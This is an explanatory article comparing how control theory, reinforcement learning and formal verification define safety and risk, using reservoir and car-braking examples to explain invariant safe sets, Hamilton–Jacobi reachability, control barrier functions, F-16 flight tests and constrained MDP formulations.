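# How control theory, reinforcement learning and formal verification define risk and safety

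## What are the three fields trying to keep safe, and what do "risk" and "safety" mean in ordinary engineering?

Control theory, reinforcement learning and formal verification all build methods for keeping automated systems from doing harm. These systems include robot arms, aircraft, power stations and, in recent years, language models. Researchers in all three fields write about "safety" and "risk", but they define the words with different mathematics. A control theorist who calls a robot safe usually means that it will never leave a set of acceptable states. In reinforcement learning, "safe" more often means that some measured cost stays low on average, and in formal verification, that no possible run of the system breaks a stated rule. Safety engineers, who certify pressure valves and railway signals, use the words differently again, to talk about people getting hurt.

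### One picture of a system

The three fields can describe the same machine in the same terms. Take a reservoir, an example that Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, use for a simple safety requirement: the water level must stay between zero and some height h, or the reservoir overflows. The level at a given moment is the system's state. An operator or a computer chooses an action, such as how far to open a gate. Rain also falls, which nobody chose, and an input of that sort is a disturbance. In symbols,

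x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t), w(t) )

where x is the state, u the action, w the disturbance, and f the dynamics, the function that turns all of them into the next state. A policy is the rule that picks the action from the observations so far; control theorists call it a controller. Running a policy from some starting level produces a trajectory, one complete sequence of states and actions, which verification researchers call a trace or an execution. The states to keep out of, here every level above h, make up the failure set.

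One option is to assume that the rain is random, with a known distribution. The probability of reaching a given level tomorrow is then the total probability of all the rainfalls that would lead to it. This is why *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) can treat the control theorist's equation and the transition probabilities of reinforcement learning as two ways of writing the same model. The other option is to assume only a bound, say no more than 100 millimetres a day, and to plan as if an opponent chose the worst rain within it. This gives a guarantee that holds for any rainfall within the bound, but not if 120 millimetres fall in a day. Wang and Chapman consider this approach suitable when engineers know the bounds with enough certainty, the bounds do not change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. They credit it with great success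 in aerospace.

### What each field takes as given

Control theorists study how to steer a system by measuring its state and correcting it. They start from a model, typically equations from physics with some unknown parameters or bounded noise, then design a controller and prove how it behaves under those assumptions. Brunke and colleagues distinguish robust control, which finds one fixed controller that works for every disturbance within the bounds, from adaptive control, which keeps adjusting the controller as data arrive. Robust methods get their guarantees by being cautious, so the machine usually performs worse when the bounds are wider. Much of the field's work on safety concerns invariant safe sets, which are regions outside the failure set where some policy can keep the system forever.

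Reinforcement learning starts from samples instead. An agent acts, its environment responds with a new state and a number called the reward, and over many attempts the agent learns a policy that collects more reward. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it for problems where the goal is obvious but how to reach it is not, such as winning at chess. The policy is often a neural network, and often nothing has been proved about it. Learning this way can also be unsafe, because an agent with no model has to try an action to find out what it does, and random actions that are harmless in chess can do damage at a dam.

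Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with checking whether a program or machine meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. The researcher supplies the specification, usually in a logical language, along with a model of the system or the program's own code. When the method succeeds, it produces either a proof that every execution satisfies the specification or a counterexample, which is an execution that violates it. Someone else normally designs the policy, although related methods can generate one from the specification. In this field, "safety property" is a technical term for a requirement, not necessarily related to danger, that can only be violated at a definite moment and in a way that nothing afterwards can undo.

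### Reward, cost and discounting

Most reinforcement learning researchers write their problems as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next, so the earlier history adds nothing. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

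r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

in which each further step into the future counts for less.

A toy version of the reservoir has two states, normal and overflowing, and the operator makes one decision a day. When the level is normal, the operator can hold the water back for later power generation, earning 10, or release it, earning 6. Holding carries a 2% chance of an overflow the next day, and releasing carries none. An overflowing day earns nothing, and the level returns to normal the day after. With γ = 0.9, always releasing is worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 60, while always holding is worth about 98, so the agent holds.

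In that sum, a flood counts as no worse than a day without revenue. The usual remedy is to add a second signal, called a cost, which here is 1 for each day of overflow. In a constrained MDP, the agent then maximises reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget. The policy of always holding has an expected discounted cost of only about 0.18, yet it floods the valley about seven days a year. The two figures differ so much because of discounting. At γ = 0.9, a flood thirty days from now carries about 4% of the weight of a flood today, compared with 74% at γ = 0.99. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and expresses a preference for earlier payoffs, which is reasonable for electricity revenue but much harder to defend for drownings.

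The word "cost" has different meanings across the fields. In control theory it ordinarily means the task objective, which the controller minimises. Brunke and colleagues point out that this is discounted reward with a minus sign. In safe reinforcement learning it usually means a signal for things going wrong, separate from the task objective.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers start from injury and work backwards to its causes. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) illustrates the terms hazard, accident and risk with a canister of high-pressure gas. The gas is the hazard, and the canister bursting is the accident. A designer can lower the risk of a burst without removing the hazard, first by choosing a material that withstands more than the expected pressure, and then by adding a valve that opens before the canister gives way.

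The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) formally defines risk and safety in the fourth part of IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, titled *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard is a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is "freedom from unacceptable risk". Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, as the canister's valve must. IEC is preparing a third edition, and its draft (2025) adds definitions for AI software. Voting on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

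IEC (2022), in an overview of the standard, gives the example of a machine that, without protection, would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces this to about one death every 800 years. The function makes deaths less frequent but does not change their severity.

The idea that safety means freedom from unacceptable risk is younger than control theory. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC took an early version of the phrase from a 1986 guide. The idea of risk as a quantity is much older. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary of safety engineering, traces it to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre and defines risk as he did, as the expected value of harm. The glossary adds that this value need not be a single number. Harm might be a list, with entries for money lost, human deaths, animal deaths and square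 kilometres of ecosystem destroyed, and one need not accept that any entry can be traded for another. A reward or cost signal is a single number, so anyone who combines several harms in one signal has to decide how much of one harm counts the same as a given amount of another.

ISO (2018), in its guidelines on risk management, gives a considerably broader rival definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect here is any deviation from the expected, good or bad, so an unexpectedly profitable year counts. ERA's *Risk*, an entry in a glossary from the European Union's railway agency, repeats this wording in the context of safety management. Wang and Chapman also adopt it, provided that someone has specified the performance criteria. The definition would appeal to a mathematician because any cost function expresses an objective, so any uncertain cost becomes a risk,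 and the same theory applies to overflowing reservoirs and late deliveries. But the objective need not involve injury, so a paper's method can greatly reduce risk in ISO's sense without making anybody safer.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The functional-safety definition depends on the word "unacceptable", which is not an engineering term. IEC explains tolerable risk as risk that is accepted "based on the current values of society". ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that draft standards, treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms and lists several factors that can determine the level: society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and cost-effectiveness. These factors can easily conflict. The guide also calls for a review of the level when advances in technology or knowledge make improvements affordable.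 An unchanged machine can therefore stop being safe under this definition because a better one has come on the market.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four "safety integrity levels" according to how far they reduce risk, but IEC does not specify which level any particular function needs or prescribe a way to determine it. For grid batteries and other energy storage, IEC advises defining intolerable risk "case by case". This is reasonable, since a nuclear plant and a garage door should not share a threshold, but someone has to choose the threshold, and the standards do not specify who.

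The ISO/IEC guide discourages the word "safe" for a related reason, which is that the public tends to understand it as protected from all hazards. It tells committees to state the objective instead, for example by writing "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". The same advice would apply to the term "safe reinforcement learning".

Bragg, an engineer at the missile manufacturer MBDA, and Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, sketch a safety case for reinforcement learning systems. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that engineers use to justify putting a dangerous system into service. The top claim in this one is that the system is "acceptably safe". Four narrower claims support it: the system is in a safe configuration now; it can change its behaviour in response to reward or punishment without creating new hazards; if it cannot, it can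 move safely into a fail-safe state; and that state is safe. Bragg and Habli also list questions that someone must answer to give the top claim a meaning, including who the users and wider stakeholders are, what those people value, and what they would accept.

Bragg and Habli do not answer these questions, and they say so. Their paper is a short workshop contribution with no experiment, and it leaves the evidence for all four claims to later work. It does show well where the choice of values enters the mathematics, which is through the reward and cost signals. They argue that there is little point in using a learning system if these signals are too protective, and that the risk rises if they are too lenient. They describe a configuration that widens the safety margin but reduces somebody's privacy, and ask how the system could tell whether the people affected would agree to this. They also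 suggest that heavy restrictions on learning could reduce safety overall, by preventing the system from discovering a safer course of action than its designers knew about. This is possible, but they give no example of it happening.

### Harm and its stand-ins

Reinforcement learning researchers do not agree on what "safe" means. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings in the literature: performing consistently, staying within constraints, pursuing the objective that people really intended, and accepting human intervention. The second is the easiest to write as an inequality, and they report that constraints on a cost are the more common approach in recent work. The third concerns whether the chosen inequality reflects what people intended.

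In all three fields, the harm people care about differs from what the formal results describe. In the reservoir example, an engineer responsible for the valley cares about drowned people and ruined houses. The control theorist proves that the water level stays below h, the reinforcement learning researcher limits the expected number of overflowing days, and the verification researcher proves that no execution of the gate software violates its specification. These results concern a set of states, a sum and a logical formula, each of which somebody chose to represent the flood. Whether a level above h hurts anyone depends on facts outside the model, such as who lives downstream and whether they can escape in time. IEC makes the same point about hazardous events in general. The proofs would also remain valid if h came from an outdated survey of the dam wall. Brunke and colleagues allow for partly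 unknown constraints that a system must learn from data, but those data must come from a source that records the harm.

The IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The investigators traced 44% of the incidents primarily to the specification and 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small and doesn't cover systems that learn. Still, the specification was the largest single source of failure, and a proof of correctness has to assume that the specification is right.

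## How does control theory define safety?

In control theory, a policy is safe if it keeps the system out of the failure set for as long as it runs. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, with distance d remaining, the failure set is every state in which d is below zero.

Control theorists rely on invariance because they can't simulate an infinite future. A set of states S is forward invariant under a policy if every trajectory that starts in S stays in S. If S contains no failure states, showing that no single step leads out of S proves that trajectories starting there never fail. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) defines a safe system by forward invariance, and *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (Jiang and Clark, 2026) still gives this as the usual definition.

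Forward invariance belongs to a system together with a particular policy. A designer who has not chosen a policy yet needs controlled invariance, which requires only that some suitable policy exists. In the notation used for the reservoir, S is controlled invariant if

for every x in S there is an action u such that f(x, u, w) is in S for every allowed disturbance w.

One action has to work against every allowed disturbance, because the disturbance isn't known when the policy acts. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) calls this the robust version of the property, and calls a controlled invariant set a safe set if it contains no failure states. The union of two safe sets is also a safe set, because the system can follow the policy for whichever set it is in. There is therefore a largest invariant safe set, also called the viability kernel, which contains every state from which some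 policy could avoid failure forever.

### Doomed states

Many states are outside both the failure set and the largest safe set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but the driver cannot prevent the crash.

If a car can brake at no more than a, it travels v²/(2a) before it stops. It is therefore recoverable only if

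d ≥ v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. If it is 39 m from an obstacle, it is still undamaged, but even if it brakes fully from that moment, it will hit the obstacle more than three seconds later at about 3 m/s.

Suppose the road may be wet, which could cut the available braking to 4 m/s². The required distance then rises to 50 m. A car at 45 m is inside the safe set if the engineer assumes a dry road, but outside it if the engineer allows for a wet one. "Doomed" here means only that some allowed disturbance would cause a crash. If the road is dry, the car stops with 5 m to spare.

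### Reachability: a game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, present it as a game between two players. One picks the actions and tries to keep the system out of the failure set, and the other picks the disturbances and tries to push it in. Whether the car crashes is a yes-or-no question, which is awkward to compute with, so the method gives each trajectory a score, namely the smallest margin it ever has from failure. For the car, the margin is simply d. The value V of a state is the score when both players play as well as possible. Hsu and colleagues write it as a recursion that runs backwards from a final time:

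V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V_{k+1}( f(x, u, w) ) }

Here g(x) is the margin in the current state, and V equals g at the final time. Because the calculation takes the minimum with g(x) at every step, it detects a failure at any time up to and including the final time.

In the car's case, the driver's best move is to brake fully, and the opponent's is to make the road as wet as the bound allows. With no time left, only cars already past the obstacle have lost. With one second left, a car at 20 m/s loses if it is closer than 18 m, because it travels that far in a second even under full braking. With two, three, four and five seconds left, the distance is 32, 42, 48 and 50 m. It stops growing there because the car comes to rest after five seconds. The value then stays at d − v²/8, which at 20 m/s is 10 for a car 60 m away and −5 for one 45 m away. The largest safe set is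 the set of states whose value is zero or more.

The calculation also yields a policy. Inside the set, the driver can take any action that does not immediately leave it. At the boundary, the driver must take the action with the highest value. A safety filter built on this rule overrides only proposed actions that would leave the set, so no other filter with the same guarantee interferes less. However, Hsu and colleagues warn of erratic motion near the boundary if the task policy keeps proposing actions that would cross it.

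In the recursion, the opponent picks the disturbance w after seeing the driver's action u. Bansal and colleagues justify this order by arguing that, whatever action the driver takes, one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst one for it, even though rain doesn't react to the driver. This makes the notion of safety conservative, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) acknowledges.

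The main practical obstacle is the size of the calculation, because the standard method stores a value for every point on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 values and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit of this approach at six dimensions. Many researchers now train neural networks to approximate the value instead. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, report that the accuracy of such networks depends heavily on which states they are trained on, and improve it by sampling states along simulated trajectories. But according to Hsu and colleagues, filters that rely on learned values come with no guarantees unless something else checks them.

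In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that a standard theorem for reading the safe set off the value function lacks a necessary condition. The set of possible disturbance effects must be convex, meaning that anything between two possible effects is also possible. In their counterexample, the disturbance pushes fully left or fully right, never in between. The theorem classes some states with a value of exactly zero as doomed, although the controller can always escape from them. Hirsch and colleagues do not consider this an immediate concern for practitioners, which seems right, since the error is confined to the boundary and engineers usually leave a margin there.

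### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula h(x) that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. It need not describe the largest safe set. For the car on a dry road, a natural choice is

h = d − v²/(2a),

the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop.

In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that, under some smoothness conditions, a set of this kind is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the boundary. His condition does not restrict what happens further inside, so a driver could hold 20 m/s down to 40 m and then brake as hard as possible. The modern definition, which Ames and colleagues survey, adds a limit on how fast h may fall everywhere in the set. A simple version is

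rate of change of h ≥ −0.5h.

As h shrinks, so does the rate at which it may fall, and it can never drop below zero.

In the car example, u is the braking deceleration. The distance falls at rate v and the speed at rate u, so h changes at a rate of −v + vu/a. At 60 m and 20 m/s, h is 60 − 40 = 20, and it may fall by at most 10 per second. The condition becomes −20 + 4u ≥ −10, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, even though it could travel another 20 m at 20 m/s and still stop in time. At the same speed, it must brake at 3.75 m/s² or more at 50 m and at the full 5 m/s² at 40 m, while beyond 80 m the condition requires no braking.

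The factor of 0.5 is a design choice. With a factor of 2, the driver could hold 20 m/s down to 50 m and would then have to brake much more abruptly. Both versions protect the same set of states and differ only in how early they intervene.

A filter of this kind applies the action closest to the driver's that still satisfies the condition. At 60 m, it raises braking of 1 m/s² to 2.5 m/s² and leaves braking of 3 m/s² unchanged. For a large class of systems, finding that action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control cycle.

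Finding h is the difficult part. The distance d alone does not work. With h = d, the condition limits v to 0.5d regardless of how strong the brakes are, so a car doing 30 m/s at 60 m satisfies it although it needs 90 m to stop. Ames and colleagues describe a more reliable construction, in which the engineer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest margin that occurs if the manoeuvre starts from x. For the car this gives d − v²/(2a) again. Machines with many moving parts rarely have such a simple formula, and Hsu and colleagues regard finding valid barrier functions efficiently as an open problem.

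Ames and colleagues also prove that the condition brings a system back to the set if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. This result requires that the system can also meet the condition outside the set. A car at 35 m and 20 m/s, for example, would have to brake at more than 5.6 m/s² to meet it, but its brakes can provide at most 5 m/s².

### Predicting ahead with a backup plan

Predictive methods check each action by simulation as the system runs, instead of describing the whole safe set in advance. At each control cycle, the computer simulates the proposed action for one step, followed by a backup policy, and checks that the trajectory avoids the failure set and ends somewhere known to be safe. If it does, the system takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over, and it will work because the computer checked it from this state one cycle earlier. Hsu and colleagues call the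 basic version model predictive shielding.

Suppose the car's computer acts ten times a second, and its backup plan is to brake fully until the car stops. At 60 m from the obstacle, the driver proposes to hold 20 m/s. This would take the car to 58 m, and if it braked from there, it would stop 8 to 18 m short of the obstacle, depending on how wet the road is. The computer therefore allows it. At 51 m, the same proposal would take the car to 49 m, where braking could be too late to avoid a collision, so the computer brakes at once and needs at most 50 m to stop. The range of possible stopping points is a simple forward reachable set, which is the set of all states the system could reach under the allowed disturbances.

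The plan must end in a set of states that the system can stay in indefinitely. For a car, standing still is enough. Hobbs and colleagues list loiter circles for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. A poor backup plan makes the filter step in earlier than necessary but doesn't make it unsafe. If the plan brakes at only 3 m/s², for example, the car needs 67 m to stop instead of 40 m. The check simulates the plan at a finite number of moments, so strictly speaking it proves nothing about what happens between them unless someone adds a margin.

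A system of this general type has saved a life. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft went into a dive over Arizona. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted the impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Stability and H-infinity performance

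Most of control theory is about goals other than invariance, the best known of which is stability. A system is asymptotically stable around a target if, when it starts near the target, it stays near and eventually settles there. A parking system that always brings the car to rest 1 m from a wall is stable, even if it overshoots by 2 m on the way and hits the wall. A car that drives around an empty car park forever without touching anything is safe but never settles.

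Safety and stability are related. Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling along every trajectory. The states below any given level of this function form an invariant set, meaning one that the system cannot leave, and the set is safe if it contains no failure states. Ames and colleagues object to using this as the general method for proving safety because it also makes the set below every lower level invariant. A car, for example, could approach its target but never back away from it, a restriction that safety does not require.

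H-infinity control has yet another goal, robust performance. It bounds how much a system amplifies disturbances. If w is the disturbance and z is the error that the engineer wants to keep small, then a system that starts at rest must satisfy

∫ |z(t)|² dt ≤ γ² ∫ |w(t)|² dt

for every disturbance with finite total energy. A smaller γ means better performance. The criterion also has a mathematical link to risk aversion, but it does not mention a failure set. An error of 5 m that lasts a tenth of a second adds 2.5 to the left-hand side, and an error of 1 m that lasts three seconds adds 3. The longer error counts as slightly worse, although only the shorter one would hit something 4 m away.

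The size of the disturbance is also unlimited. In a linear system, a gust twice as strong causes an error twice as large, so if gusts can push the error toward a fixed boundary at all, a strong enough gust will push it past. An engineer who also assumes a bound on the energy of the gusts can sometimes derive an invariant set from an H-infinity design, but this requires a separate proof. A system can also be safe despite very poor H-infinity performance, like a car that wanders across its whole lane in every breeze but never leaves the lane.

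### Are worst-case sets too cautious?

Critics of this approach usually complain that planning for the worst case stops machines from doing their jobs. Robots designed to assume that any pedestrian might step anywhere can fail to move at all, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that abandoned attempts to merge into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

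Widening the bounds can also leave no safe states. If the braking might be as low as 0.5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 400 m to stop, and if it might be zero, no distance is enough for a moving car. Hsu and colleagues mention an extreme model in which the disturbance alone determines the next state. This model is consistent with any possible data, and its largest safe set is empty if there is even one failure state.

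A guarantee establishes that a system will avoid certain failures under stated conditions, which is how Hsu and colleagues answer critics who accuse the field of chasing "absolute safety". Engineers of self-driving cars already write such conditions down as an "operational design domain", for example dry roads in daylight. This answers the charge that the standard is impossible to meet, but it does not help someone choose the bound. Bounds of 4 m/s² and 0.5 m/s² both give valid theorems, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. A popular compromise is to tighten the bounds as a robot observes the people around it, but Hsu and colleagues concede that safety is then usually no longer guaranteed for all time without further assumptions about how people behave.

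Some of the caution arises because engineers can rarely compute the largest safe set, so they use a smaller one. This caution is unrelated to the disturbances, and better methods can reduce it. Jiang and Clark cover an irregular safe region with several simple barrier functions and switch between them. In their experiments, this protects a larger region than a single complicated formula does.

### The F-16 flight tests

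In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a barrier-function filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. To their knowledge, nobody had used a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

The design combines a barrier function with a backup plan. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area while holding its altitude. The computer simulates this turn from the current state, and defines h as the smallest margin that occurs along the way, also counting whether the turn finishes in time. It then mixes two commands:

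command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh) when h is positive and λ = 1 otherwise.

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, the backup turn has full control. The designers choose the constant β, which sets how gradually control passes from the pilot to the backup turn.

The team ran 14 test scenarios over five flights, in which a human pilot tried to break the limits. In one, the software imposed a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed against both, but the aircraft stayed between them and the pilot always kept partial control. In another, the pilot flew straight at a virtual fence and then tried for about 25 seconds to roll into it, but Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to the fence. The longest test lasted about ten minutes and combined the fence with a floor and a limit on g-force.

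Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate. Their data support this for the altitude and fence limits, but not for the g-force limit, at least if safety means invariance. The aircraft repeatedly exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the team capped the command sent to the controls instead of building the limit into the safe set, and the real aircraft overshot the command. The excess was small and probably harmless, but invariance requires that the aircraft never leave the safe set, even slightly. The team also found that the aircraft oscillated up and down when the pilot pressed against an altitude limit, and that the filter intervened rather far from the floor, a familiar problem of excessive caution.

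These flights are good evidence that the method can run on a fast aircraft and withstand a hostile pilot, but weaker evidence for worst-case guarantees. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass and leaves out wind, so the proof does not cover any of the disturbances that reachability analysis accounts for. The paper does not compare Guardrails with another filter in the same scenarios, and its first author runs a company that sells this kind of technology. The floor was also set in software, thousands of feet above the ground, so a mistake would have spoiled a data point rather than caused a crash.

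## How does reinforcement learning define safety?

Unlike control theory, reinforcement learning has no single definition of safety. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five, including the Oxford dictionary's and a requirement that an agent can reverse its mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, after it, or both. This definition identifies which problems belong to the field but doesn't specify what a safety constraint is.

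García and Fernández identified four groups of existing methods that change the agent's objective. Worst-case methods maximise the lowest return a policy could produce. In an example they take from Heger, one policy earns 311 on average but can earn as little as 44, and another always earns 310. An agent that maximises average return picks the first policy for one extra point, while a worst-case agent picks the second. Risk-sensitive methods subtract a penalty from the expected return, based on, for example, the variance of the return or the probability of reaching an error state. Constrained methods maximise return among the policies that stay within some limit. The last group borrows other measures from finance.

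Constrained methods have since become the usual approach, although García and Fernández had reservations about them. A typical constraint at the time was a minimum expected return, so a policy could count as safe if its expected return was high enough. They objected that the threshold is hard to choose, that the constraint does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term, and that return and its variance are poor measures of danger in most risky tasks. A separate cost signal addresses the last objection, but the first two still apply.

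### Why expected cost became the default

In the standard constrained MDP, or CMDP, the agent must

maximise E[ Σ γ^t r(t) ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t c(t) ] ≤ b

where c is the cost, b is the budget, E is the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, and Σ adds up the steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain its popularity by the fact that cost has the same form as reward. A researcher can therefore merge the two into one signal, r − λc, and give it to an ordinary learning algorithm. The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm raises the price when the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under.

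In the toy reservoir, always holding the water back is worth 38.2 more than always releasing it, but it leads to an expected discounted total of 0.177 overflows, so the two policies tie at a penalty of about 216 per overflow. The agent always holds if the penalty is lower and always releases if it is higher. If the expected discounted total is instead limited to 0.1, the best permitted policy chooses at random each normal day, holding with a probability of 56%, and is worth about 82.

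*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the constrained problem has the same optimal value as the version that subtracts a penalty for cost, provided the penalty is set correctly. The proof requires reward and cost to be linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, and at least one policy to have a cost strictly below the budget, as always releasing does here. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that, taken at face value, this makes constrained learning no harder than ordinary learning apart from finding the right penalty, but that penalty does not determine the right policy. At a penalty of 216, always holding, always releasing and every mixture of the two score equally, and most of the mixtures that hold more often are over budget.

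The result also assumes a single known or learnable model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities could lie anywhere in a range and the policy must satisfy the constraint in the worst case. The two problems then have different optimal values unless the range shrinks to a single point.

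### Seven constraints

Wachi, Shen and Sui collect seven ways to write the constraint. In each, a run lasts a fixed number of steps and costs are never negative. "Almost surely" means with probability one.

| Constraint | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[ Σ γ^t c(t) ] ≤ b | Averaged over runs, the discounted total stays within budget. |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[ Σ γ^t I(t) ] ≤ b, where I(t) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere | Averaged over runs, the system spends little time in the failure set. |
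| Joint chance constraint | P( the state is unsafe at any step ) ≤ b | Only a small share of runs ever enter the failure set. |
| Expected cost at each step | E[ c(t) ] ≤ b(t) for every t | At each step, the average cost across runs stays within that step's limit. |
| Almost-sure total cost | P( Σ γ^t c(t) ≤ b ) = 1 | Every run stays within budget. |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | P( c(t) ≤ b ) = 1 for every t | No step of any run costs more than b. |
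| Almost-sure cost at each step, varying limit | P( c(t) ≤ b(t) ) = 1 for every t | No step costs more than that step's limit, which can change like the speed limit along a road. |

Researchers also limit the variance of the return or its conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst outcomes.

When a constraint applies to the average over runs, a safe run can offset an unsafe one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Sauté RL* with a simulated double pendulum whose only randomness is its starting position. They trained policies with two standard methods for constraining expected total cost, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and a Lagrangian method. The policies kept the safety cost low from some starting positions and prioritized the task from others. They met the constraint on average, but the safety cost of individual runs varied widely.

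A limit on the total over all steps makes sense for things that accumulate. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car, which must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. A limit on each step is better when even one event is too many.

The almost-sure limit on each step comes closest to the control theorist's definition. If the cost is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, any fixed limit below 1 forbids entering the set. This constraint also has the problem of doomed states. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent whose current limit is 0.1 when every available action costs 0.5. Every action breaks the limit, so the agent needed to act earlier, like the car 39 m from the obstacle.

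### Turning a total into a limit on each step

Wachi, Shen and Sui also show how some of these constraints convert into others. Their main tool is a variable η for the budget that remains:

η(0) = b, and η(t+1) = ( η(t) − c(t) ) / γ.

Since costs are never negative, the total stays within budget exactly when each step's cost is at most the remaining budget, c(t) ≤ η(t). Suppose the reservoir may overflow on two days in a season and costs are not discounted. The remaining budget is 1 after the first overflow and 0 after the second, so the operator must then release water for the rest of the season.

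With discounting, the remaining budget grows after every dry day, because later costs count for less. At γ = 0.9, a budget of 0.1 allows no overflow for about the first three weeks and then allows one, although the valley is no emptier. Sootla and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by not discounting the safety cost in their own method.

The survey uses η to convert constraints on total cost into constraints on the cost at each step. The limit at each step is the average of η(t) if the constraint is on expected cost, and η(t) itself if the constraint must hold almost surely. For the joint chance constraint, the survey gives only a stricter substitute, which limits the expected undiscounted number of steps spent in the failure set. This also limits the probability of ever entering the set, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent there.

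The weakness of these conversions is that the survey defines the limits b(t) as fixed numbers given by the problem, whereas η(t) depends on the cost the policy has already incurred. Suppose an operator can let a reservoir overflow on Monday, Tuesday or both, at a cost of 1 each time, and the total budget is 1. The budget permits an overflow on either day but not both. Fixed daily limits that leave the operator this choice of day must allow a cost of 1 on each day, which also permits overflows on both days, so no pair of fixed limits reproduces the budget.

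For almost-sure constraints, the conversion can be made sound by letting the limit depend on the past. Sootla and colleagues do this by adding the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy can depend on it, and imposing a large penalty once the budget falls below zero. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues do it by revealing each limit to the agent only when it reaches that step.

The same repair does not work for expected total cost. The converted limit is an average over all the runs the policy could have had, which an agent in the middle of one run cannot observe. It also changes whenever the policy changes, so a designer cannot set it before searching for the best policy. The algebra is correct, but it restates the original limit on total cost instead of replacing it with something easier. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues say that expected total cost is outside the scope of their step-by-step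 method, but they claim to convert expected visits to unsafe states, which is a special case. The limit they derive depends on the policy in the same way.

Sootla and colleagues also tested whether a policy needs its remaining budget as an input. When they removed this input in the double pendulum task, the policy left much of the budget unused and performed far worse. Removing it made little difference on a single pendulum that always started near the same position, because the remaining budget at any given moment was similar across runs.

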